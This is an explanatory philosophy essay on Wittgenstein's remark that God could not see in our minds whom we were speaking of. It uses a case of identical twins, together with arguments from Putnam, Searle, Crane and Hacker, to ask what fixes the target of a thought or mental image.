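# Why looking inside a mind would not show whom its thoughts are about

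## The remark about God looking into our minds, and what it claims

Thoughts are about things, such as a brother, Paris or a dragon. Philosophers call this property *aboutness*, or *intentionality*, and words and pictures have it too. A long-standing question is what makes a thought about one particular person rather than another. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) returned to this question from the 1930s until the last years of his life, and part of his answer is a single sentence about God looking into people's minds.

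Suppose a woman called Ruth shares a train compartment on Tuesday with a man who has a bad cough. His name is Daniel, and he has an identical twin, Simon, whom Ruth has never heard of. On Thursday she thinks of the man. She pictures a face, silently says "I hope he's seen a doctor", and feels slightly worried. An observer sees everything in her mind at that moment, including every detail of the image. Ruth is thinking of Daniel, but the face fits Simon equally well, the word "he" could refer to any man, and the worry doesn't include a name. If Simon had sat in the compartment on Tuesday, with the same cough and the same coat, the observer would have found exactly the same things in her mind on Thursday, but Ruth would have been thinking of Simon.

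### The sentence and its neighbours

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) made the general claim that if God had looked into our minds, God "would not have been able to see there whom we were speaking of". The German text has *Seelen* (souls) where the English has "minds", and *dort* for "there", a word that is important to the claim.

Most of the older literature cites the remark by its place in Elizabeth Anscombe's translation: Part II, section xi, page 217. In the fourth edition (2009), P. M. S. Hacker and Joachim Schulte retitled Part II "Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment" and numbered its remarks. The sentence is now §284 of the Fragment. It also appears in Wittgenstein's preliminary studies, in the first volume of *Last Writings*, where Weber (1998), in *Representation and Intention*, cites it as §108. None of this material had reached a final form when Wittgenstein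 died. Most of it comes from manuscripts of October 1948 to spring 1949, which Hacker and Schulte describe as work in progress. Nobody knows how far the order of the manuscript sheets is Wittgenstein's own. That is a reason to be careful about resting much on one sentence, particularly since whatever argument Wittgenstein gives for it is in the surrounding remarks.

A little before the remark about God, Wittgenstein considers someone who has said "Wait for me by the bank" and is asked whether he meant this bank as he said the word. Wittgenstein compares this with asking a man whether, on his way to see a friend, he intended to tell the friend such-and-such. Both questions concern a definite stretch of time, but neither asks about an experience during it. On this account, images may accompany and illustrate what a speaker means, but they are not the meaning. In the remark directly before the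 one about God, two people say that at a certain word they both thought of a particular man. Wittgenstein supposes that each silently said the same words to himself. He replies that even these words would be "only a germ", because they must belong to a language and to a context before they can really express the thought of that man.

A few lines after the remark about God, he adds that meaning something is not a process that accompanies a word, because no process could have the consequences that meaning has. For example, if Ruth means Daniel and not his twin Simon, news that Simon is in excellent health does not answer her worry. It is hard to see how a mental picture or a pang could, by itself, determine which news would answer it.

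The remark mentions speaking, while the one before it mentions thinking. McDonough (2019), in *Wittgenstein's "Private Language Argument" and the Issue of God's Omniscience*, misquotes the sentence, writing "thinking of" where Wittgenstein has "speaking of". The error matters little, because in a passage that Weber quotes from another collection, Wittgenstein has a person's thoughts connect with a man in the same way as the things she says out loud. Weber also shows that the matter had long occupied Wittgenstein, who repeatedly asked what makes my image of him into an image of *him*. In *Philosophical Grammar*, a work of the 1930s, he declared that the whole problem of representation lay in that question.

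### Aboutness, reference, target and content

*Reference* is narrower than aboutness. It is the relation between a name, word or thought and the particular thing it picks out, as "Everest" picks out one mountain. If a child wants a dog for her birthday, and any dog will do, her wish is about something but doesn't refer to any particular dog.

The other two terms come from Weber, who explains them with a map. The *target* of a picture is the thing it is supposed to be of, and its *content* is how it represents that thing as being. The target of a street map of Manhattan is Manhattan's street plan, and part of its content is that Fifth Avenue runs along the east side of Central Park. If a printer's error moved the avenue to the west side, the content would change and the map would be wrong, but it would still be a map of Manhattan. Thoughts also have a target and content. The target of Ruth's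 thought is Daniel, and its content includes that he is ill and perhaps needs a doctor. The word "whom" in the remark refers to the target. An observer could learn a great deal about what Ruth takes the man to be like and still not know which man he is.

Even if Ruth had a name in mind, it might not settle whom her thought was about. Weber argues that the target of a sentence containing a name can differ from the name's bearer. In one of his cases, someone who is asked who was married to Marie Antoinette wrongly answers "Napoleon". The name belongs to Napoleon, but Weber says the answer's target is Louis XVI. This is debatable, since it seems at least as natural to call the answer a falsehood about Napoleon. His other case is better. A man wrongly believes that one of the regulars at the local golf course is Gerald Ford, the former American president, and remarks that ex-president Ford has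 new loafers on. He may well be speaking of the golfer in front of him, even though the words "ex-president Gerald Ford" do not fit that golfer.

### Why God's knowledge is not in question

In the remark, God sees everything in our minds but still cannot see whom we were speaking of, because that is not among the things to be found there. A reader could mistake this for a claim about secrecy, an extreme version of the familiar worry that nobody can know what goes on in another person. But that worry is about limited access to a mind, and God's access here is complete.

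Wittgenstein also objected to picturing the mind as a locked room. He says "hidden" is the wrong word for what a person says silently to himself, and he imagines a man who always guesses correctly what I am saying to myself. It doesn't matter how the man does it. My truthful confession that he is right is what shows that he is. My memory might be deceiving me, but Wittgenstein says that by this stage it appears that what went on within me "is not the point at all". Similarly, a mind-reader who got Ruth's silent sentence word for word would be no better off than a lodger who overheard her say it aloud in the kitchen. Both would know the sentence, but either might still ask who "he" is.

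The remark denies only that God could learn whom we are thinking of by looking into our minds. McDonough rightly gives this answer to the protest that an omniscient God would surely know whom Ruth had in mind. God could find out in some other way, such as by looking at the train on Tuesday. Banknotes offer a rough parallel. An expert with a microscope will find no difference between a genuine note and a perfect forgery, however good the microscope, because what makes one of them genuine is where it came from.

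McDonough uses the point more ambitiously. Wittgenstein's private language argument is meant to show that nobody could have a language which only he could possibly understand, and its main example is a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. McDonough argues that God could compare the man's sensations with his diary entries, so there would be a right and a wrong use of "S" after all, and the private language argument fails. Defenders of Wittgenstein will ask what makes two of the sensations count as the same *S* in the first place. The modest point about looking elsewhere doesn't depend on any view about private languages, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

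### How much the observer may inspect

"Looked into our minds" is vague, and the strength of the claim depends greatly on what the observer can see. That might be only the *passing contents* of a person's mind, meaning the images, inner words and feelings present to her at a given moment. It might be the whole course of her past experience. Or it might be her *whole inner state*, which is everything inside her at that moment, including the structure of her brain and her *dispositions* (what she would do in circumstances that may never arise).

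The argument is easy for the passing contents, and Ruth's case comes close to proving it. Few people, on reflection, would insist that a face and the word "he" determine which twin she has in mind. But this does not establish very much, because someone who grants it can say that the rest of her mind, above all her memories, determines which twin she means.

Suppose the observer could also replay Ruth's past as she lived through it. This would show that the face in her mind on Thursday came from the man on the train. If she had known both twins, one from the train and one from a choir, it might be enough to tell which acquaintance she had in mind. But it would not show who the man on the train was. Tuesday would have seemed exactly the same to her if Simon had been in the seat, and an observer who notes that the passenger was Daniel has looked at the compartment as well as at Ruth's experience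 of it. Some philosophers would object that seeing Daniel and seeing Simon are different experiences, however alike they seem. That is a defensible way to talk, but it makes Daniel himself part of the experience, so an observer who inspects the experience is no longer looking only inside Ruth.

The argument is hardest to make when the observer can see Ruth's whole inner state, including how she is disposed to answer questions. If asked whom she means, Ruth will say the man with the cough on Tuesday's train; if asked about her sister, she will give an address. An observer who knew the town and could predict all such answers would rarely doubt whom she meant. Showing that even her whole inner state does not determine this requires comparing Ruth with a woman who is the same in every cell and every disposition, but whose travelling companion was Simon. The second woman gives the same answers,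 but hers are true of Simon. Many philosophers accept the comparison. Others reply that two people so alike must be thinking the same thing in any sense that matters to psychology, and that only their circumstances differ.

The remark fits better with a narrower view, on which God sees only passing contents. The remarks next to it concern images, silent words and accompanying processes, which are all contents of this kind. Some indirect evidence also comes from Weber, who reports that Wittgenstein elsewhere tentatively classed intentions as mental dispositions, with the reservation that nobody perceives such a disposition in herself as a matter of experience. If intentions were dispositions and God could see dispositions, he could apparently see whom we meant, or come close to it, which the remark denies. But the demand for a language and a context gives some reason to extend the claim beyond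 passing contents, since the people who share a language with Ruth, and the events that led up to her thought, are not inside her on any reading.

### The form of the argument

The reasoning has the same shape whatever the observer may inspect. Let F be the facts about Ruth that lie open to the observer, and T the target of her thought. To say that F *fixes* T is to say that no two possible situations agree completely in F and differ in T. One pair of situations that does so is enough to refute the claim, and the twins provide it:

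1. With Daniel on the train, F holds on Thursday and Ruth is thinking of Daniel.
2. With Simon on the train, F holds on Thursday just the same, and Ruth is thinking of Simon.
3. So F does not fix whom Ruth is thinking of.

This pair of cases is a reconstruction, since Wittgenstein's remark says only what the silent words would need. The pair is useful because it shows where an opponent has to object. The argument is valid, so an opponent must reject a premise, and people nearly always reject the second. They may deny that F would be the same, arguing that a thought of Daniel already differs, for the thinker, from a thought of Simon. Or they may deny that the target changes in a way that matters to what Ruth thinks. Nobody can defend F by pointing out that the face resembles Daniel, because it resembles Simon equally well.

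The conclusion is also weaker than it can sound, because it allows that F may be excellent evidence about T, as a fingerprint is evidence about a burglar. F may even be a necessary part of what fixes T, since without some memory of Tuesday, Ruth would not be thinking of either man.

If the argument succeeds, F does not settle which man Ruth is thinking of. The argument alone does not show whether something outside F helps to settle it or whether nothing settles it at all. To reach the first, milder conclusion, a philosopher must add that Ruth really is thinking of one man and not the other. Something outside F must then help to determine which man it is, and the obvious candidate is who sat in the compartment. To reach the second, more radical conclusion, the philosopher must show that the outside facts do not settle it either. There would then be no fact about whom she meant, which philosophers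 call *indeterminacy*, and God would not find an answer even by looking at the train, the town and the whole of history.

Wittgenstein did at times write about God in this more radical way. People are inclined to say that the sequence 7777 either occurs somewhere in the decimal expansion of π or does not, and that God sees which, even if we don't. Wittgenstein distrusted this use of God. As McDonough reads him, there is no fact to know until somebody has done the calculation, so God can be omniscient without knowing it. Most mathematicians would object that the digits are fixed whether or not anyone calculates them. The example is still useful because, unlike in the case of the twins, looking elsewhere would not help.

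McDonough accuses Saul Kripke, the American philosopher whose 1982 book made a radical reading of Wittgenstein famous, of finding no fact in his mind that settles what he means by a word and inferring that there is no such fact anywhere. McDonough thinks the only thing missing is what Wittgenstein called a "superlative fact", an item in the mind that would point to its object by its own power. Ordinary facts about human life, on his view, can still determine what people mean. He is right that the absence of such a fact from the mind does not imply that there is none elsewhere. But his account of Kripke is incomplete, because Kripke's sceptic also examines behaviour and dispositions, and the conclusion that no fact settles meaning has to be judged on that wider search.

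The wording of the remark about God favours the milder result. Wittgenstein says what silent words need in order to really express the thought of that man, and he would have little reason to state this requirement if he believed nothing could meet it.

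## Why a mental image is not of someone because it looks like him

The most vivid thing in Ruth's mind on Thursday is a face. If anything in her mind singles out one man, it seems to be this face, and the obvious explanation is that it looks like him. This explanation relies on the *resemblance view*, which holds that a picture or mental image is of whatever it most resembles. Daniel's twin is a problem for this view, but a defender could treat twins as a rare exception, since most people have no double.

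The view has some appeal, because people can recognise a man from a drawing at once but cannot get from the name "Daniel" to the man without learning whose name it is. If likeness were enough, an image would also need no language or setting to be about someone. Nothing in Ruth's head is oval or unshaven, so by "resembles" a defender presumably means that having the image is something like seeing the man.

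### The burning college and the bad portrait

In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34, Wittgenstein considers a man who imagines King's College on fire. A questioner asks how the man knows that it is King's College and not a very similar building, and suggests that his image might fit a dozen others. The man still has no doubt that he is imagining King's College. He may well be right, and the image may also fit the other buildings. If both are true, the match between image and building cannot be what makes it an image of King's College.

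Mental images are often vaguer than this exchange suggests. Someone who pictures the college chapel will rarely find a definite number of windows in the image, and the less definite an image is, the more buildings fit it equally well. A defender could insist that some building always fits best, even if only slightly. But suppose that a chapel in Ontario, which the man has never heard of, matches the image slightly better than King's does. It is hard to believe that he has been imagining the Ontario chapel. The defender could exclude it by counting only buildings that the man has seen, but then his history helps to fix the target, and likeness alone does not. The restriction is also too strict, because one can imagine a person one has never seen, as Weber notes from Wittgenstein's later remarks.

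Weber also objects that the resemblance view misdescribes how people know what they are imagining. On that view, the man would have to work out what his image is of, as he might with an old photograph, but he doesn't. This objection is weaker, because a defender can say that likeness fixes the target whether or not anyone checks it, just as a ring is gold or not whatever its owner believes. The defender would then have to accept that the man could be completely wrong about which building he is imagining, simply because of a chapel in Ontario.

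In the same notes, Wittgenstein asks what makes a portrait a portrait of Mr N. He rejects similarity because it must make sense to call a portrait good or bad. (His own answer is the intention, although he denies that this is a particular state of mind.) If a street artist drew Daniel so clumsily that the result looked more like Daniel's postman, most people would call it a bad picture of Daniel, but on the resemblance view it would be a good picture of the postman. Ruth's image of Daniel can also be inaccurate, for example by giving him a fair beard when his is dark.

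If likeness determines whom a picture is of, a large enough error changes whom it is of, and it is then no longer an error. Weber concludes that the view rules out inaccurate pictures. This is slightly too strong, because a picture could get Daniel's beard wrong and still resemble him more than it resembles anyone else. But how wrong a picture of Daniel could be would then depend on who else exists and what they look like. A drawing of him could stop being of him because a stranger grew a moustache and came to resemble the drawing more than Daniel does.

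### Likeness runs both ways

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made a simpler objection in *Languages of Art* (1968). If a portrait resembles the Duke of Wellington, the Duke resembles the portrait just as much, but he is not a picture of it. Everything resembles itself perfectly, but hardly anything depicts itself. Cars from the same assembly line resemble one another far more closely than any painting resembles a car, yet none is a picture of the others.

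So likeness is not enough for depiction. Another of Goodman's examples suggests that it isn't enough even if only pictures can depict things. A Constable painting of a castle is more like other paintings than it is like the castle, yet it depicts the castle. The same applies to mental images. Ruth's image on Thursday surely resembles her image on Wednesday more than it resembles a man of flesh and blood, but it is an image of the man. A defender could reasonably reply that only likeness in how things look matters, but this doesn't explain why, when two things look alike, one of them is a picture and the other is its subject.

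### The man on the hill

Whether a picture fits something also depends on the rule used to compare them. In §139 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein supposes that someone hears the word "cube", pictures a drawing of a cube, and then applies the word to a triangular prism. The prism seems not to fit the drawing, but Wittgenstein says it is easy to imagine a *method of projection* on which it does. A method of projection is a rule for getting from the features of a picture to the features of its subject, like the rules mapmakers use to flatten a globe. Under an odd but consistent rule, a correct picture of a face might look nothing like the face.

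A note attached to the same section describes a picture of an old man leaning on a stick as he walks up a steep path. The picture might look just the same if he were sliding downhill in that position, and Wittgenstein says that perhaps a Martian would describe it that way. This ambiguity is about what the man is doing, not which man he is, but it is still a problem for the resemblance view, because nobody can say what a picture most resembles without some way of reading it.

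Even if the mind supplied a diagram of the method of projection along with the picture, that would not settle what the picture represents, because the diagram is another picture that people could apply in different ways. Wittgenstein makes this point in §141, using a diagram in which lines connect two cubes. A third picture explaining the diagram would raise the same difficulty.

Philosophers disagree about how much Wittgenstein's picture of a man on a hill shows. Jerry Fodor, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), paraphrased Wittgenstein's remark as saying that a picture of a man walking uphill corresponds equally to a man sliding down backwards. *Wittgenstein's philosophy of pictures* (Nyíri, 2006) objects that Fodor left out the end of the remark, where Wittgenstein says he doesn't need to explain why we don't describe the picture as a Martian might. On Nyíri's reading, many pictures are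 unambiguous because of their settled place in human life, and some need no words at all. One of his examples is a figure that people can see as either a white cross on black or a black cross on white. Wittgenstein thought that even a child who couldn't yet talk might point out the two crosses. Wittgenstein's papers also contain some 1,300 diagrams, which suggests he didn't believe that pictures need a verbal interpretation to have meaning.

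This correction is fair, but it doesn't save the resemblance view. If people see a man going uphill because of how human beings live and walk, then something besides the lines on the paper determines what the picture shows.

### The ant and the spilled paint

Hilary Putnam began *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) by arguing that even a striking likeness, with no close rival, is not enough to make an image a picture of someone. In his example, an ant crawls across sand and its track happens to form a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, or a picture of him, and isn't trying to draw anything. It has therefore not made a picture of Churchill, although a passer-by could use the track as one.

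A defender may say that likeness works differently for mental images, since a track in the sand is outside anyone's mind. Putnam's next case is about mental images. He imagines a distant planet with people but no trees, where nobody has ever seen or imagined a tree. A passing spaceship drops a picture of one. The people puzzle over it, and one of them forms a mental image exactly like one that somebody on Earth might have of a tree. This image might still seem to be of a tree, because it is causally connected to real trees through the picture.

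Putnam therefore changes the story so that the marks on the sheet are spilled paint that looks like a tree only by accident. The mental image is the same as before and still matches a tree perfectly, but no such chain connects it with trees. Putnam concludes that it is no more an image of a tree than the ant's track is a picture of Churchill.

Anyone who says the image on the treeless planet is of a tree has to explain why it isn't equally an image of a stage prop, or of a giant fungus with the same outline and colours. An image of a tree on Earth looks just as much like those other things, but the person who has it has seen trees and talked about them. The image on the treeless planet may still represent something, such as a brown upright thing with a green top, and Putnam's case doesn't show otherwise. Some philosophers hold that an experience can have that sort of content without any connection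 to things outside the mind.

### The super-likeness

Many people will still feel that mental images are different from paintings and ant tracks. An imaginary speaker in §389 of the *Investigations* says that however closely a painting resembles its subject, it may still be a picture of something else, but a mental image is by its nature the image of this thing and of nothing else. Wittgenstein comments that this is how one might come to regard a mental image as a "super-likeness".

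The speaker is right that mental images differ from paintings in one way. If a painting of a Gothic chapel turns up in an attic, its owner can sensibly wonder whether it shows King's or somewhere else, but a man who imagines King's College on fire has no such doubt about his image. Likeness doesn't explain this difference. Mental images usually have less detail than paintings, and even a perfect image of Daniel's face would also match Simon's. If the speaker means something other than likeness, he has only renamed the fact that needed explaining.

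In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein proposes testing claims like this by replacing the mental image with a painted one and seeing whether it does the same job. Suppose that on Thursday Ruth had looked at a small painting of the face instead of imagining it. Nobody would think that the painting by itself determined which twin she meant. Wittgenstein suspects that the mental image seemed to do better only because it had an occult air. Someone who believes that experience has special powers will reply that the swap removes the very thing that matters. That may be so, but they then need to explain what the experience adds, and saying that it is of Daniel and nobody else does not explain this.

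A simpler explanation of why the man doesn't wonder about his image is that he was already thinking of King's College when he formed it. A painting, by contrast, can outlast every record of what the painter meant it to show, so its viewers may have to wonder. Wittgenstein compares the man's declaration that the image is of King's to writing "Portrait of Mr. So-and-so" under a picture. Someone who writes such a title isn't reporting something they discovered in the paint. People also do sometimes wonder about their own images, as when a woman who is falling asleep pictures a face and asks herself whose it is. If every mental image were a super-likeness, it is hard to see how she could fail to know.

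### What an image contributes

In his essay "Imagination, Experience, and Possibility" (1985), the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke gave an example that shows how much of what a person imagines can be missing from her image. Suppose she imagines a suitcase, and then imagines a suitcase with a cat completely hidden behind it. The image may be exactly the same both times, but she imagines a cat only the second time. According to Peacocke, she supposes that the cat is there, and this supposing is part of what she imagines although the image doesn't show it.

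Later writers call what a person adds in this way the *assigned* content of her imagining. Peter Kung, in "Imagining as a Guide to Possibility" (2010), contrasts it with the qualitative content that the image provides, such as colours, shapes and their layout. Assigned content includes labels, which identify the people and things in the scene, and stipulations about the rest of it. "King's College" is a label, and the hidden cat is a stipulation. Assigning content is easy, since a person can use the same image of a man at a desk to imagine Daniel, Simon or a waxwork of either. Kung is therefore wary of arguments that something must be possible because a person can imagine it. Daniel Munro and Margot Strohminger, in "Are We Free to Imagine What We Choose?" (2021), doubt that a person can always label an image as she chooses. In their view, the image's history can prevent her from imagining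 what she intends to. On either account, the look of the image does not settle whom it is of.

An image helps determine how a person represents her target. Ruth's image may give the man a beard and tired eyes, neither of which is in the words "the man on the train". Wittgenstein uses the phrase "picture by similarity" for a picture that is correct only if it resembles what it represents, and most mental images of faces are plausibly of this kind. If Ruth's image is of Daniel, how well she has remembered him depends on how closely it resembles him. But an image's content also depends partly on its target. Weber points out that the same round figure may represent a coin's face as circular or a person's head as spherical, depending on which it is a picture of.

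The details of a mental image are useful but fallible evidence of whom it is of. If Ruth had met both brothers, and only Simon had a scar, a scar on the face she pictured would suggest that she was thinking of Simon. But she might be thinking of Daniel and have given him his brother's scar by mistake.

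## Why inner words and acts of meaning do not settle the matter either

Suppose Daniel had introduced himself on the train, so that on Thursday Ruth silently says "I hope Daniel has seen a doctor". A name doesn't work by likeness, so it no longer matters that Simon has the same face. But thousands of men are called Daniel, and the sound of the name doesn't determine which one she means. It isn't enough that Ruth has met only one, either. If Simon had been on the train instead and had given his brother's name, she would have said the same words on Thursday, and most people would say she was worried about Simon.

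Adding "the man on Tuesday's train" would not help, since that description fits whichever twin was there. Wittgenstein makes a related point in the *Blue Book* about a man who imagines King's College on fire. Saying "King's College" to himself as he imagines it connects his image only to the words, not to the college. Whatever connected those words with the college may have happened long before.

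### The hypnotised speaker

Words must also mean something to the person who has them in mind. In *Brains in a vat*, Putnam describes a man who knows no Japanese but thinks a series of Japanese words under hypnosis. The hypnotist has told him that he understands the language, and he feels that he understands the words as he thinks them. But if someone interrupted to ask what they meant, he would find that he couldn't say. Putnam adds that the illusion might fool a Japanese telepath. Still, the man doesn't understand the words, and he isn't thinking about whatever they describe.

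The telepath is in much the same position as God in Wittgenstein's remark, if God sees only passing contents. The case is convincing about those contents, but an observer who could also see the hypnotised man's dispositions would soon see that he doesn't understand Japanese, because he can't answer a question in it or translate a single line. Some philosophers would object that real understanding has a feel of its own, which hypnosis could not copy. That may be true, but a feeling is probably not what the man lacks, since people understand "pass the salt" with hardly any feeling.

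### Meaning him

A more natural answer is that Ruth was thinking of Daniel because she *meant* Daniel. Wittgenstein gives the same answer about portraits and calls it "obvious, and correct". But he denies that intending is a particular state or process that accompanies the drawing or speaking.

Wittgenstein's first reason is that people call many different things intending. Someone who is trying to copy an ellipse may look back and forth, measure, and curse when it comes out wrong, or may just say "I'm going to copy this" and draw. A matching result doesn't make it copying, since one person can try to copy the ellipse and fail, and another can draw the same ellipse by chance. Wittgenstein finds only overlapping resemblances between the cases. This argument is not conclusive, because one hidden process could underlie many different actions, as one infection can cause many symptoms.

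He also suggests an experiment in which someone says "It will probably rain tomorrow" and means it, then repeats the meaning without any words, even silent ones. If meaning accompanied words as a tune accompanies the words of a song, this should be easy, since anyone can hum a tune by itself. Most people will find it hard to know what they are supposed to do. Others say that they often think without words, and they may be right. But someone can still ask what makes a wordless thought that it will rain tomorrow a thought about tomorrow.

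Even if Ruth has a special feeling when she means Daniel, one that nobody can describe any further, "Ruth means Daniel" is not a description of that feeling. Wittgenstein considers a similar case, that of expecting a person he calls B. He has no objection to calling a certain sensation "the expectation that B will come", but "B" is then only part of the sensation's name, as "Bright" is part of "Bright's disease", an old name for a kidney disease. Learning what Bright's disease is doesn't teach anyone what Smith's disease would be. By contrast, anyone who understands "Ruth means Daniel" and knows who Simon is will also understand "Ruth means Simon", without having to learn about a second feeling.

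### The arrows

The *Blue Book* also contains an argument against any inner item that is supposed to give words their meaning by interpreting them. Wittgenstein imagines someone who orders a man to walk in a certain direction by drawing an arrow. People normally walk the way the head points, but two people could agree to follow arrows backwards, for example to deceive a third. The difficulty then develops as follows:

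1. The arrow on its own allows two readings, towards the head or towards the tail.
2. To exclude one of them, the person giving the order draws a second arrow below the first. If the second points the same way as the first, the man should read the first normally. If it points the opposite way, he should read the first backwards.
3. The second arrow also allows two readings. If the man reads it backwards, he will misread the first arrow as well.
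4. A third arrow, added to explain the second, has the same problem, and so does any later one.

Moving the second arrow from the paper into the mind makes no difference. Wittgenstein imagines an English speaker who silently says a German sentence to himself with every English sentence he speaks. We could call the German sentence the meaning of the English one, but the German sentence is also made of words, and someone could ask what those words mean.

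Wittgenstein asks what distinguishes a meaning from one more sign, if the meaning is supposed to be the last interpretation, the one that nobody can interpret again. In a column of arrows where each arrow interprets the one above it, anyone can call the bottom arrow "the meaning". But this is only a decision to add no more arrows, and it doesn't make the bottom arrow any better able to determine a direction than the top one.

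The argument shows only that if an arrow on paper cannot by itself determine which way to walk, another item of the same kind in the mind cannot do so either. It doesn't show that people must interpret every sign before they can use it, which would make reading impossible. Wittgenstein points out that someone who receives a telegram in cipher translates it into ordinary language and then simply reads it. The obvious reply to the argument is that meanings differ in kind from arrows on paper and don't allow a second reading.

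Wittgenstein once held a view of this sort. In his first book, the *Tractatus* (1921), a sentence represents a possible situation because someone thinks of that situation in using it. Hopkins explains in *Wittgenstein and the Life of Signs* that this account treats thoughts as representations too, made of mental elements that stand for things as words do. Wittgenstein told Bertrand Russell that he didn't know what these elements were, and that psychology would have to find out. Hopkins observes that Wittgenstein takes for granted in the *Tractatus* that the mental elements refer to things. A reader who asks how the word "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon therefore learns only that something in the speaker's mind refers to him.

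### The charge of magic

Putnam considers an argument that thoughts, and the mind that has them, must be essentially different from physical objects, because no physical object can in itself refer to one thing rather than another, and thoughts obviously do. He replies that this is too quick, because "just postulating mysterious powers of mind solves nothing", although he agrees that how reference is possible is a real problem.

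Putnam thinks it is magical thinking to suppose that an inner word or image has a necessary connection with what it represents, like the old belief that learning a person's "true name" gives power over him. People lose the belief in true names once they see that a name belongs to someone only because others use it for him.

Putnam's examples support this for words and images, since each describes a word or image without its usual reference. They support it less well for intentions. The hypnotised man has the words without the understanding, but nobody has described a man who intends to speak of Daniel although his intention isn't about Daniel. Putnam also proposes that concepts are signs used in a certain way. If "a certain way" means "to refer to trees", the explanation already includes reference. If it means only a pattern of sounds and movements, he still has to explain how such a pattern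 amounts to referring to anything.

### Searle's reply

The American philosopher John Searle gave the opposing view its best-known form in *Intentionality* (1983). He distinguished *intrinsic* from *derived* aboutness. A map is about Manhattan only because people make and use it that way, so its aboutness is derived. Beliefs, fears and intentions, Searle held, have theirs intrinsically. On his view, to believe that it is raining is already to represent the weather as rainy. The believer doesn't look at an inner sentence and take it to be about rain, so there is nothing to interpret and no regress begins.

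The regress can even support Searle's view. If everything that is about something got its aboutness from something else, that aboutness would have no original source. But people do think about things, so something must have aboutness of its own, and mental states are the obvious candidates. Searle also rejects the charge of magic, since he regards mental states as ordinary biological products of the brain. His view also fits what thinking is like. When Ruth worries on Thursday, she doesn't examine her worry and decide to treat it as a worry about Daniel.

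Searle takes aboutness as basic and doesn't claim to explain it in simpler terms. That is not a fault in itself. Physicists take electric charge as basic, and nobody calls charge magical, because physicists can say which particles have it, how much they have, and how they behave because of it. Someone who takes aboutness as basic should similarly be able to say what makes one thought about Daniel and another about Simon.

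Searle's point about the regress doesn't supply this. It shows at most that Ruth's thought needs no interpreter, but whom the thought is about may still depend on something outside her. A footprint in wet cement is Daniel's whether or not anyone interprets it, but only because he stepped there. If only what is inside a thinker mattered, Ruth and her exact double, who travelled with Simon, would have to be thinking of the same man, and it is hard to see which brother that would be.

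Searle's answer to cases like this was that perceptions and memories refer to their own causes. On this account, Ruth's memory represents the man whose presence led to this very memory. The other woman's memory does the same, and since the memories are two different events, Daniel fits one and Simon fits the other. Ruth may not have anything so complicated in mind. But even if she does, God would find in her mind only a description, and would have to look at the train to see which man fits it.

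Searle may be closer to Putnam than their dispute suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* reports that he appears to accept Putnam's causal constraint, which says that a word refers to a thing only if it is causally connected to that thing in a suitable way. But it also counts him as an internalist, someone who holds that what is inside a thinker fixes what she thinks.

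### Whether grammar removes the problem

In his later work, Wittgenstein suggested that people look for a special link between a thought and its object because they misunderstand how they talk about thoughts. His main example is expectation. On Monday a man can expect the postman to come on Tuesday, although the visit may never happen. His expectation already determines what would fulfil it, which can seem mysterious. But "the expectation that the postman will come" and "the expectation that the postman's coming would fulfil" are two descriptions of one expectation, and anyone who knows how to use the word "expectation" can move from the first to the second. Wittgenstein called such facts *grammatical*, and he concluded in §445 of the *Investigations* that an expectation and its fulfilment make contact in language.

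Crane, in *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, accepts the rule but argues that it leaves too much out. He imagines that he expects the postman to bring his mail, and that the local parson, Mr Smith, has secretly taken a second job as a postman. When Smith brings the mail, he fulfils the expectation. Nobody could learn this from the grammar of "expect", because it depends on a fact about Smith. Crane therefore thinks we should describe the expectation as a *representation* of a type of event, so that any event of that type would fulfil it. He concedes that this is not a solution, since "representation" may be just another word for aboutness.

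In *Intentionality and the Harmony between Thought and Reality* (2011), Hacker replies that the parson is irrelevant. Wittgenstein's puzzle was how a person can tell from an expectation what would fulfil it, and nobody can tell from this one that the parson will come. Hacker gives the parallel case of someone who is ordered to "Leave the room" and jumps out of the window. He has obeyed, because that is one way of leaving a room, but nobody could have worked out from the order alone that he would jump.

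Hacker seems right that Crane's example doesn't bear on the puzzle as Hacker states it. But solving that puzzle doesn't help much with Ruth's case. By Wittgenstein's rule, the hope that Daniel has seen a doctor is the hope that would be fulfilled if Daniel had seen one, and the hope that Simon has seen a doctor is the hope that would be fulfilled if Simon had. Both statements are true, but neither determines which hope Ruth has.

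Crane and Hacker also disagree about whether thoughts are representations. Crane borrows a remark from §201 of the *Investigations*, that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation. He suggests that some ways of representing the world likewise need no interpretation, which brings him close to Searle. Hacker answers that people can sensibly ask what any representation means, but not what their own thoughts mean. He adds that every representation has features besides what it represents, such as the colour of the ink or the tone of the voice, whereas thoughts are "all message and no medium".

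The first of these arguments has little force against Crane and Searle, who already agree that thinkers don't interpret their own thoughts. The second is doubtful because thoughts may have a medium in the brain that thinkers never notice, as the young Wittgenstein supposed when he left it to psychology to identify their elements. Hacker holds that the aboutness of thought depends on the aboutness of language. That is plausible for Ruth's hope about a doctor, but less so for a dog that waits at the door for one person and ignores everyone else.

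## What connects a thought with one particular person

Ruth's thought on Thursday is about Daniel, apparently because she shared a compartment with him and not with Simon. But this explains only one case, not what in general connects a thought with one person out of all those it might suit. Wittgenstein looked for the connection in the surroundings of the thought, including what came before and after it. Other philosophers wanted a rule that would cover every case. One proposal is that the thought is about whoever fits what the thinker believes. The other is that it is about whoever is at the origin of the name or information she is using.

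### Two friends with the same name

In *Zettel*, Wittgenstein (1967) imagines having two friends with the same name and writing a letter to one of them. He asks what makes it a letter to this friend and not the other, since the contents might suit either and he hasn't yet written the address. He answers that the connection may lie in what led up to the letter, but also in what follows it. For example, one friend may have written to him last week, and he may later put that friend's street on the envelope, but someone who read only the letter would learn neither fact.

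In a similar remark, Wittgenstein describes a man who suddenly thinks of someone and pictures him, without telling himself whose picture it is. Wittgenstein suggests that perhaps something the man later said or did made it a picture of that person. This is odd if it means that events on Friday can determine whom a thought on Thursday was about. Ruth would still have been thinking of Daniel on Thursday afternoon if she had died that night.

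Wittgenstein's *Investigations* offers a partial answer. Someone in pain, who can also hear a piano being tuned, says "It'll soon stop", and is later asked whether he meant the pain or the noise. Wittgenstein asks whether his reply reports a connection or makes one, and suggests that we can say both. The reply is also about the past, because it implies that he would have given a particular answer if someone had asked him at the time.

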